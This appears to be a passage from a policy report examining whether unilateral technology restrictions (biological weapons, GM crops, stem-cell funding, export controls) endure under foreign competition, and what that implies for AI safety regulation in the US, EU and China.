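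If customers return quickly after a control is lifted, it had probably diverted them to foreign suppliers. If they don't return, the result is harder to interpret, because foreign suppliers may have been growing anyway, or the control may have done lasting damage by giving them time to improve. The satellite orders of 2004 and 2015 suggest that not many buyers were waiting for the rule to end, while the Emirates' decision to break off talks in 2021 fits either explanation.

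On this evidence, the satellite rule certainly diverted Chinese orders and some from allied countries, but it probably caused well under half of the fall in revenue share. American refusals diverted some drone sales in the Gulf and Jordan, and far fewer elsewhere. In both cases sales moved slowly, partly because a satellite takes years to build and an air force keeps its drones for a decade or more. A company that uses an AI model over the internet can switch suppliers in days, so an AI restriction could drive customers away much sooner than either of these controls did.

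## Which restrictions by one country or bloc have lasted?

Some restrictions have lasted for years while foreign competitors carried on. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and never went back to them, although the Soviet Union secretly built a far larger programme. The European Union has kept genetically modified crops out of nearly all its fields since the 1990s. From 2001 to 2009, the US government refused to pay for most research on human embryonic stem cells, while laboratories in Britain, Israel and Singapore continued the work. The controls on encryption, fast computers, satellites and drones were loosened, but they are well known partly for that reason, so they are a poor guide to how often restrictions are loosened.

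### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

By the late 1960s the US Army had filled small bombs and spray tanks with bacteria, viruses and toxins and stored them in refrigerated bunkers in Arkansas. The programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work when President Richard Nixon ended it, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defences such as vaccines and detectors. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins.

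The decision followed a six-month review requested by Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The reviewers concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* notes that a disease takes days to disable an enemy, that the wind can carry it back to the attacker's side, and that the agents have a limited shelf life. The United States also already had nuclear weapons to deter any attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, added that cheap weapons capable of killing large numbers of people would mainly help countries that could not afford nuclear weapons, and that American research would show those countries how to make them.

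Nixon said biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He also had political reasons. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had brought criticism at home and abroad, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died in Utah after a nerve agent drifted from a nearby Army test site. A State Department history says the administration wanted the announcement to prepare the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

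The main argument against restricting chemical and biological weapons was foreign competition. According to Time's *Banning the Germs*, the Pentagon had insisted that it needed them to match the Soviet Union's. Nixon overruled it on biological weapons but kept lethal chemical ones for retaliation. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded his decision, told officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer to two separate programmes.

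The United States also stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, but it started again in 1987, and the Reagan administration justified this by pointing to the Soviet chemical arsenal. The American restraint on biological weapons lasted, though it began in the same year as the chemical one and involved the same rival. The most obvious difference is that American commanders thought they might need chemical weapons in a European war. Another is that a treaty banned the production of biological weapons by 1987, while no such treaty covered chemical weapons until the 1990s.

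### The Soviet programme and the American response

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Nixon sent it to the Senate that August, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), and it came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention, so the American restriction was formally no longer unilateral, but the Soviet Union violated the convention from the start.

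Around 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but the US government publicly voiced its suspicions in 1980. It learned how large the programme was only when senior scientists defected, one to Britain in 1989 and another, Ken Alibek, to the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed.

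The renunciation did not reassure Soviet weapons scientists. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had hidden their work better. They were wrong, but they had no way to check. They could also point to a small breach, since a Senate committee found in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin that it should have destroyed.

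The Soviet Union was collapsing by the time defectors confirmed the scale of its programme, which removed much of the reason to match it. But this timing only partly explains why the United States never resumed its own programme. The Reagan administration believed throughout the 1980s that the Soviet Union was cheating, and it was expanding most of the American arsenal, yet it responded to the biological threat by spending more on defence against it. A Soviet anthrax bomb made vaccines and protective masks more valuable to the United States, but it did not make an American anthrax bomb more useful, because nuclear weapons could already deter a Soviet attack. This matches the third payoff table, where restricting is better whatever the rival does. The convention gave the administration another reason to hold back, because breaking the treaty would have made it hard to accuse Moscow of doing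 the same.

### Modified crops in Europe

American farmers began planting large areas of genetically modified crops in 1996. Most were transgenic, meaning they carried a gene from a species they could not breed with. One type of maize, for example, has a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain caterpillars. European law already required a permit for each genetically modified crop. After October 1998 the EU stopped issuing permits, and in June 1999 several governments said they would block new permits until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

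The EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified crops had no basis in any published regulation. It ended in May 2004, after new EU rules on these crops had taken effect, when the EU allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn. By then, the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had unduly delayed approvals and that six member states lacked a proper risk assessment for their bans on crops the EU had already approved. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

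Exporters had won the case, but European farmers planted hardly any more modified crops than before. In 2013, a record year, they grew about 150,000 hectares of the caterpillar-resistant maize, nearly all of it in Spain. That was less than 0.2 percent of the EU's arable land. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation without proving a risk, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory.

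Consumers could easily do without these crops, because conventional maize tastes the same and costs little more. The costs fell mainly on seed companies and some farmers. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. A complete ban would have hurt livestock farmers most, but they could still use imported feed. The EU imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly from countries where nearly all soy is genetically modified. The EU thus restricted its own growers far more than foreign ones, and the imports reduced pressure that might otherwise have ended the restriction.

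Opponents of genetic engineering give a different reason for its absence from European fields. In September 2026 a coalition of breeders and food companies attributed this to opposition from consumers and the market, according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, an article on a campaign site. If they are right, the law lasted partly because few people wanted to do what it forbade. Spain's experience suggests that the law and national politics mattered too. Its government allowed the resistant maize, many of its farmers had trouble with the caterpillar, and in 2013 about 30 percent of Spanish maize was the resistant type.

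### Gene editing and the case for competitiveness

Newer techniques can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot or add DNA from plants it could breed with. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law on genetically modified organisms covered crops made by new methods of mutagenesis, which alter existing DNA. The European Parliament and member governments relaxed the rules in June 2026.

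The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants with changes that could also have occurred in nature or through ordinary breeding. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them as conventional plants. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, which still need a risk assessment and a permit. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that organic farmers may not use plants from either category, and that member states may ban growing category 2 plants.

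Foreign competition was explicitly part of the case for the law. The regulation mentions the competitiveness of European farming and the EU's strategic autonomy. When the Council, which represents the member states, backed the text in April, it also cited fair conditions for European companies and less dependence on other countries, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi tehnici genomice*. Developers outside the EU were already selling gene-edited plants or had them in advanced development, including low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant maize.

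The regulation also gives reasons that have little to do with foreign competition. One is the accumulated safety evidence. Another is that laboratories often cannot tell an edited plant from one that acquired the same mutation by chance, so inspectors could not reliably enforce the old law, especially for imports. Laboratories can usually detect transgenic crops, and the EU left the rules on those unchanged. The crops that foreign breeders were about to sell were also the ones the EU had most trouble identifying, so it is hard to say how much competition contributed to the change.

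The regulation relaxing the rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover edited plants until then, according to the European Commission. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports two challenges in the EU's courts, one by the Slovak government and the other by organic breeders and their allies. The companies and farm associations that sued in September argue that the number of changes to a plant's DNA does not measure risk, since a small change can have a large effect, according to taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*. They also fear that pollen from edited plants will spread into crops they sell as free of genetic engineering. The lawsuits do not automatically suspend the regulation, but the judges in either case could strike it down.

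### Stem cells without federal money

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, which makes them valuable for research and possibly for treating disease. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Isolating them destroys an embryo a few days old, which many Americans consider taking a human life.

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines, or self-renewing stocks of cells, that already existed. Scientists could still legally create and study new lines with money from companies, charities or state governments. Thomson had used funding from the biotechnology company Geron because Congress had already barred federal money for research that destroyed embryos.

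The limit still made the work harder. A laboratory that used newer lines needed separate staff, equipment and supplies that no federal grant had paid for. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reported that Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California said he was limiting his work in the field because raising private money took so long.

Several states then funded the research themselves. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) reports that California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, and that by 2007 states were providing $250 million a year. The number of publications followed a similar trend in all states until about 2007, then rose steeply in the five states that had started funding first and fell in those that offered no funding. American scientists also turned to foreign partners.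 Almost 30 percent of their papers on these cells had a co-author abroad, usually in a country with permissive rules, where laboratories could supply money or cell lines that a federal grant could not.

### Did American research fall behind?

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated what would have happened without the limit. They counted later papers that cited the most important human embryonic stem cell papers from before August 2001, and did the same for early papers on RNA interference. RNA interference is a way of switching genes off that scientists discovered at about the same time, and the limit did not affect it. American output fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, with most of the shortfall in 2001–2003. It recovered between 2004 and 2007, mainly through elite universities and work with foreign partners.

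Vakili and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant overall effect. They counted 1,847 papers on these cells up to 2010 and credited 34 percent to the United States, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference. The two results may both be right, because scientists published only 42 of those papers in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe early slump would barely affect the total. The comparison with RNA interference may also understate the policy's harm. An American laboratory had made the breakthrough, so without the limit the country might have produced more than its usual share.

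Work on creating new cell lines, which Bush most wanted to avoid supporting, did decline in the United States relative to other stem-cell research. That work made up less than a tenth of the field's publications.

Countries with tighter rules fell much further behind in human embryonic stem-cell research. Vakili and colleagues put ten countries in this group, including Germany, France and Japan, most of which made some of the research illegal. Between 1999 and 2010, the ten produced 11 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 percent of other stem-cell papers. A scientist who loses one source of funding can look for another, but a criminal ban applies however the research is funded.

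Evidence that scientists emigrated is weaker. Roger Pedersen, a prominent researcher at the University of California, moved to Cambridge in England in 2001, but he announced the move in July, a month before Bush's decision. He may have been reacting to the long uncertainty before the decision. A large exodus should have reduced the American share of publications, but no lasting reduction had appeared by 2010.

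Congress voted to relax the limit in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both bills. President Barack Obama lifted it on 9 March 2009, seven weeks after taking office. The restriction ended because the president changed, not because the United States had lost its lead. Supporters of relaxing the limit had warned that the country would fall behind, but it was still publishing about four times as many papers on embryonic stem cells as Britain, its nearest competitor. The moral conflict had also eased a little by then, because in 2007 researchers in Japan and Wisconsin had turned ordinary human skin cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic ones.

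### Comparing the three

| | Biological weapons | Modified crops | Stem-cell funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value, as the restricting state saw it | Low | None | None |
| Substitutes | Good: nuclear and conventional weapons | Good: conventional crops, imported feed | Poor at first, better once states paid |
| Who bore the cost | Army laboratories and their staff | Seed companies, some farmers | Laboratories that relied on federal grants |
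| Public support | Broad | Broad, by most surveys | Divided, with growing support for the research |
| Stayed in force? | Yes, since 1969 | Moratorium until 2004; permit rules remain, looser for edited plants from 2028 | Until 2009 |
| Bound in practice? | Yes, apart from small breaches | Yes for growing, hardly for animal feed | Yes for federal grants; for research as a whole, mainly until 2003 |
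| Achieved its aim? | Avoided a weapon the country did not need; did not stop the Soviet Union | Kept the crops out of most fields, but not out of the food chain | Kept federal money out of new lines; did not stop others creating them |

None of these governments thought it was giving up something its armed forces needed, and the people with the most to lose had, or soon found, an alternative. By contrast, customers of encryption software and satellite makers needed the restricted products, and the available substitutes were foreign companies' versions.

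Three cases chosen because they lasted can suggest that restrictions survive when they cover things of low military value, but cannot prove it. Testing this would require listing all restrictions of this kind, including the forgotten ones, and checking whether those covering things of low military value lasted longer. Morality may also help explain the three cases. Many people think it is wrong to spread disease, alter food or destroy embryos, and a government may find it easier to keep a restriction that voters regard as a moral matter. American chemical weapons count somewhat against this explanation, because people had condemned poison gas since the First World War and the United States still resumed production. Nuclear export controls count against a simple rule about military value, because they cover something of enormous military importance and have lasted, though with many supplier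 countries taking part.

### How closely does advanced AI fit?

Bush's restriction on stem-cell funding is the least useful precedent for AI. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier development, so developers could continue if a government only withheld its own money. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic, for example, did not stop the company from releasing Fable 5. To restrain such a company, a government has to limit what the company may train or sell. Such limits are closer to the German and Japanese laws than to Bush's policy, and Germany and Japan did fall behind.

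As with modified crops, a wary public could keep a restriction on AI in place long after trading partners had objected. But European shoppers have given up very little by avoiding modified maize, while a company that does without the newest AI models falls further behind its competitors with every release. Europe could also inspect grain shipments at its ports, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. It may be as hard to tell which model helped write a report or a piece of software as it is to tell an edited plant from a natural mutant.

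The danger from advanced AI is most like that of biological weapons, because an accident or an attack could spread far beyond the country that caused it. A government could renounce a model built specifically to design pathogens for much the same reasons that Nixon gave. General-purpose models are harder to give up because the same abilities have both good and harmful uses. Nixon could destroy the bombs and keep the vaccine research, but a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

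American officials also value AI far more than the reviewers of 1969 valued germ weapons. The United States openly seeks dominance in AI, and its officials regard China's progress as a reason to move faster. To reach the same result as in 1969, a review today would have to conclude that a particular AI system added little to American power even if China had it. That is conceivable for a model whose developers could not control its behaviour, but much less likely for one that reliably did what its operators wanted.

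## Do safety rules at home put a country's developers behind?

Most AI rules that governments have passed let developers sell a model as long as they test it, register it or report accidents, which is a much lighter burden than giving up a technology. Opponents say that even these duties slow a country's own developers while foreign rivals carry on. The setbacks measured so far are mostly delays of weeks or months, and no country has clearly lost a lead in AI because of its safety rules. But these rules have rarely kept a leading model off the market, so there is little evidence about what a stricter rule would do.

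### Rules for sellers and rules for producers

A safety rule can apply to everyone who sells in a market, or only to developers based in the country. The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. If Moonshot wants to sell a model in Germany, it has the same duties as the French developer Mistral. By contrast, a law that forbade European companies to train models above a certain size would bind Mistral but not Moonshot, which could train larger models and sell them to Mistral's customers.

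A rule for sellers can still hurt home developers more than foreign ones. Suppose compliance costs €5 million a year. That is 5 percent of revenue for a local company with sales of €100 million, but 0.05 percent for a foreign company with sales of €10 billion. Legislators often exempt small companies for this reason. The local company probably also makes a larger share of its sales at home, so the rule affects more of its business.

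Some laws apply to all sellers but in practice mainly bind domestic producers. California can fine a company that has offices and customers in the state, but it has little power over a Chinese developer that posts its model weights online and earns nothing in California.

### The Brussels effect

Foreign companies sometimes adopt a large market's rules everywhere to keep selling in that market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. For example, the EU required new phones to have a USB-C charging port from the end of 2024. Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in September 2023, although no other large market had required it.

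Bradford gives five conditions. The market must be too large for companies to give up. Its regulators must be able to enforce rules, and its politicians must want strict ones. The rule must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to local consumers. Finally, it must be impractical or expensive to make one version for the regulated market and another for everybody else.

Suppose a developer makes a profit of €100 million a year in Europe, and following a European rule there costs it €30 million. The developer will stay in Europe. Following the rule in the rest of the world would cost it another €20 million in lost sales. If a separate European version costs €40 million to maintain, the developer will sell the compliant version everywhere. But if it only needs a €2 million filter to comply, it will add the filter for Europeans and change nothing elsewhere.

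AI meets the last condition only in part. A company that hosts its model can usually tell which country a user is in, so it can filter answers or refuse service there. But the weights are the same everywhere, so tests done for Europe also cover the model used elsewhere. This makes a duty to test the model more likely to have effects outside Europe than a duty to label its answers. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

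The Brussels effect protects a rule that covers everyone who sells in a country, because a foreign developer that ignores the rule loses that market. It doesn't protect a rule that covers only the country's own developers. When Commerce ordered Anthropic in June to turn away foreign customers, for example, Z.ai could offer them GLM-5.2 without losing anything.

A safety rule that applies to everyone selling AI models in a country, including foreign developers, protects home developers only in that market. If complying weakens or delays their models, they may lose customers in other countries unless they sell a different version there. Foreign developers can also build dangerous models and sell them elsewhere, so the rule can fail to prevent a pandemic that starts abroad even if it is commercially sustainable for decades.

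### The argument about China

David Sacks, a former White House official and prominent critic of strict AI regulation, has warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Others have made this argument for years. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against safety regulation, where he called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

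The best evidence for this argument is that the American lead is short. Most measurements in 2026 put it at four to seven months, even shorter than Sacks's estimate. If every American model had to wait three months before release and Chinese models did not, a six-month lead in what customers can buy would shrink to three months.

That loss would happen only once, however. Each later model would also arrive three months late, so the lead would stay at three months. A rule that slowed research would do more damage in the end. If American developers progressed 10 percent more slowly and Chinese developers kept their pace, the six-month lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and disappear after five years. The argument is therefore much stronger against a rule that limits training, or the revenue that pays for it, than against a fixed waiting period. A waiting period does even less harm if the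 developer would have spent the time testing the model anyway.

Sacks does not oppose every restriction. Five days after Moriarty's article appeared, he defended the order that took Fable 5 off the market. In November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, he predicted that they would create a federal department to approve all frontier models. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), this time he complained about censorship and surveillance.

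### Voluntary tests in Washington, binding laws in the states

The argument about China has influenced the White House. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI testing a few hours before the ceremony. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, quotes him as not wanting to "get in the way of that lead". Sacks and other technology figures had reportedly called Trump before he cancelled, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

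Trump signed a revised executive order on AI on 2 June. The May draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the final text cut this to 30 days. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up voluntary tests by the National Security Agency and states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law.

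Congress has been less willing than the White House to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order calling for a national framework that would override state AI laws that "stifle innovation", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) justified it as a way to strengthen American competitiveness. That July, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A second attempt to limit state regulation, attached to a defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

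Several US states have passed their own AI safety laws. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It does not require them to get approval before releasing a model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois governor signed a similar law in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

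These state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. Its safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would make frontier developers publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside reviews (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than its own rules.

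Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that senators from both parties want the government to be able to block unsafe models, with a right for companies to challenge the decision in court. Such a law would go well beyond requiring developers to publish plans and report incidents, so the argument that safety rules shrink a country's lead would apply to it more strongly.

### China's filing system

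Graylin and Rosenwasser reply to people like Sacks that China already regulates AI. It has had rules on recommendation algorithms since 2021, on synthetic media such as deepfakes since 2022 and on generative AI since 2023. Under the 2023 rules, a company must have its service assessed for security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, this requirement applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most public chatbots.

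According to Sheehan, the tests require a company to ask its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as subverting the state or discriminating by age, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". The company also has to screen the training data. At first some developers waited several months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

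The process has since become faster. In February 2026, officials in Beijing said that filing there now took two months on average (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). The number of filed services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025) and 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The authorities also enforce their rules, and one campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke them, according to Merits & Tree.

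During these years Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones. Sheehan credits China's researchers and its large technology companies for this, not the rules. He says the government limited the damage from the rules by issuing narrow ones quickly and then revising them. Regulators who at first barely understood the technology learned about it from regular meetings with the companies.

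### How far the Chinese example goes

China regulates its AI developers, and its record is strong evidence that review before release doesn't always ruin an AI industry. Sheehan is right that China demands far more than Trump's order does, since China's compulsory filing takes two months on average, while the order involves 30 days of voluntary testing. A law that could keep a frontier model off the market because of its capabilities differs from China's filing requirement in several ways.

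A content test is easier to pass than a test for dangerous capabilities. If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer about Chinese politics, its developer can add a filter or train it a little more, and the model will write software as well as before. But a model's ability to break into networks may be inseparable from the programming skill that customers pay for. Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days over a single bypass of its safeguards. Neither Sheehan nor Graylin and Rosenwasser give an example of China holding back a leading model because it was too capable.

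The Chinese rule also covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts research and systems that a company uses internally, so a developer can train a model, use it and sell it abroad before filing anything. The lags measured in 2026 generally run from the day a developer released its weights, so they may include no filing time.

China's filing rule applies to companies that sell models in China. The main foreign sellers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not offer their models there, so Chinese developers compete at home mostly with companies that also have to file. An American rule that delayed American models worldwide would not protect American developers in this way.

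The filing figures also cover only the 748 services that completed the process, not the companies that gave up. Nobody knows what those companies would have built, or whether China would have caught up sooner without the tests.

Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that if American caution depended on China being cautious too, China had already met that condition. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China will not slow down "complete BS". But China's tests were designed mainly to control political speech, so a country worried about cyberattacks gains little from them. They did not stop Z.ai from publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which can turn browser security fixes into attacks.

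They also cite Beijing's steering of its companies away from Nvidia's H200 chips as evidence of Chinese restraint, since a country rushing to build AGI would surely have wanted them. But a government that expected a long race and wanted to compete using its own hardware would do the same.

### What Europe postponed

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess the risks, test the models by attacking them and report serious incidents. If a developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it and demand that it withdraw a model from the European market.

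Two weeks before those powers took effect, the EU was completing a law that postponed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applications or controls a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date for uses like hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, it delayed the start by a year, to 2 August 2028.

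The regulation gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies need to comply were late, many national authorities were not ready, and the burden was heavier than expected. The regulation mentions competitiveness in its call for better standards, but does not cite foreign rivals as a reason for the new dates.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause, partly to protect European competitiveness. The Commission proposed the delay that November, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The official reasons for the delay may be true, but concern about competitiveness may also have contributed.

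The delay helps companies that make or use high-risk systems, many of them European, while the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies, stayed on schedule. The regulation also moved machinery, one of Europe's strongest industries, largely out of the Act and under its own safety law. This relief looks more like a response to complaints from European industry than an attempt to catch up in frontier models. The same regulation also adds a restriction, a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent.

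### What have European rules cost?

The easiest effect to see is that American companies have launched several AI products later in Europe.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 |

The AI Act is very unlikely to have caused these delays, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Google had to satisfy Ireland's data protection regulator about Bard, and Apple blamed EU competition rules that apply to large platforms. Such delays hurt European customers and companies that wanted to build on the American products, but they give an advantage to competing developers like Mistral.

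Estimates of compliance costs are mostly forecasts. In 2021 the European Commission expected that a high-risk system costing €170,000 to develop would need another €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for outside verification, adding 5 to 9 percent to the development cost. A study for the Commission estimated that a company with no quality-management system might also spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. This would be a minor expense for a large manufacturer, but it could keep a start-up out of the market. These figures are a poor guide to compliance costs for frontier models, which are far more expensive to train and are subject to different requirements.

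The best measurements concern an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found that the GDPR led to the exit of about a third of the apps in Google's store, while the number of new apps fell by half. This is strong evidence that a rule for sellers can reduce the number of products on sale. But the GDPR covers any developer with European users, including foreign ones, so the result does not show that European developers lost ground to foreign competitors.

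There is no good count of AI companies that have left Europe because of the AI Act. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave if it could not comply, but within days he said it had no plans to go. The threat may still have had some influence, because governments were negotiating the Act at the time. Later that year France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

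### Europe was already behind

Europe's shortage of leading AI companies is older than the AI Act, which the Commission first proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. The shortage is still the favorite example of opponents of regulation, and even Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that it shows the risks of overregulation, made worse by a lack of venture capital.

Google bought DeepMind, then Europe's most promising AI laboratory, in 2014. According to the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 reached a value of a billion dollars, and 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Money was already scarce. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2023 at $67.2 billion in the United States, $1.9 billion in Germany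 and $1.7 billion in France. Investors may already have been reacting to the coming Act, but a law still under negotiation is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

Countries with lighter rules have not done much better. Japan, whose 2025 AI law has no penalties, also has no developer level with the American or Chinese leaders. Britain left the EU before the Commission proposed the AI Act, but its best-known AI laboratory belongs to Google.

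Older European rules are harder to rule out as a cause. The GDPR, which makes training models on personal data riskier, had been in force for more than four years when ChatGPT appeared. Britain kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so comparing Britain with the EU cannot show how much the law contributed.

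## Do rival governments exploit a restriction or copy it?

Rival governments may impose restrictions of their own, although warnings that safety rules will make a country lose its lead usually assume they won't. Chinese companies tried to profit from the American order of June 2026, as Z.ai did in its advertising for GLM-5.2, but on 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of its largest models. In earlier decades, other governments sometimes adopted American controls, though once, in 1982, close allies ordered their companies to defy one.

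### What the Chinese draft covers

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The commerce and science ministries want to add 40 entries, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. Six of the AI entries would be bans and 17 would be licence requirements, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. One ban would cover AI that writes and disguises malicious software capable of attacking critical infrastructure. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if it meets certain benchmarks. Some designs for AI and memory chips would also need one.

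The entry that matters most to foreign users covers the core technology of large models, meaning their weights, source code, architecture and training methods. A developer would need a licence if its model crossed any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, used Epoch AI's estimates to work out which Chinese models crossed a threshold in October.

| Threshold | Chinese models that crossed it |
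|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ training operations | None (the largest took about 2 × 10²⁵) |
| At least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Global top ten | Unclear, because the ministries named no ranking |

The United States used the first threshold in its Diffusion Rule, and no Chinese developer is close to it. The second will soon affect more companies. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A developer could avoid the second threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, but the rule would then be limiting the size of its model.

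The top-ten test is much vaguer. A model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it. Ranking organisations often disagree, so a developer may not know whether it needs a licence. The threshold also moves as competitors improve. In a statement carried by ITHome, the Commerce Ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That would make this a rolling control, like the last case in the break-even model.

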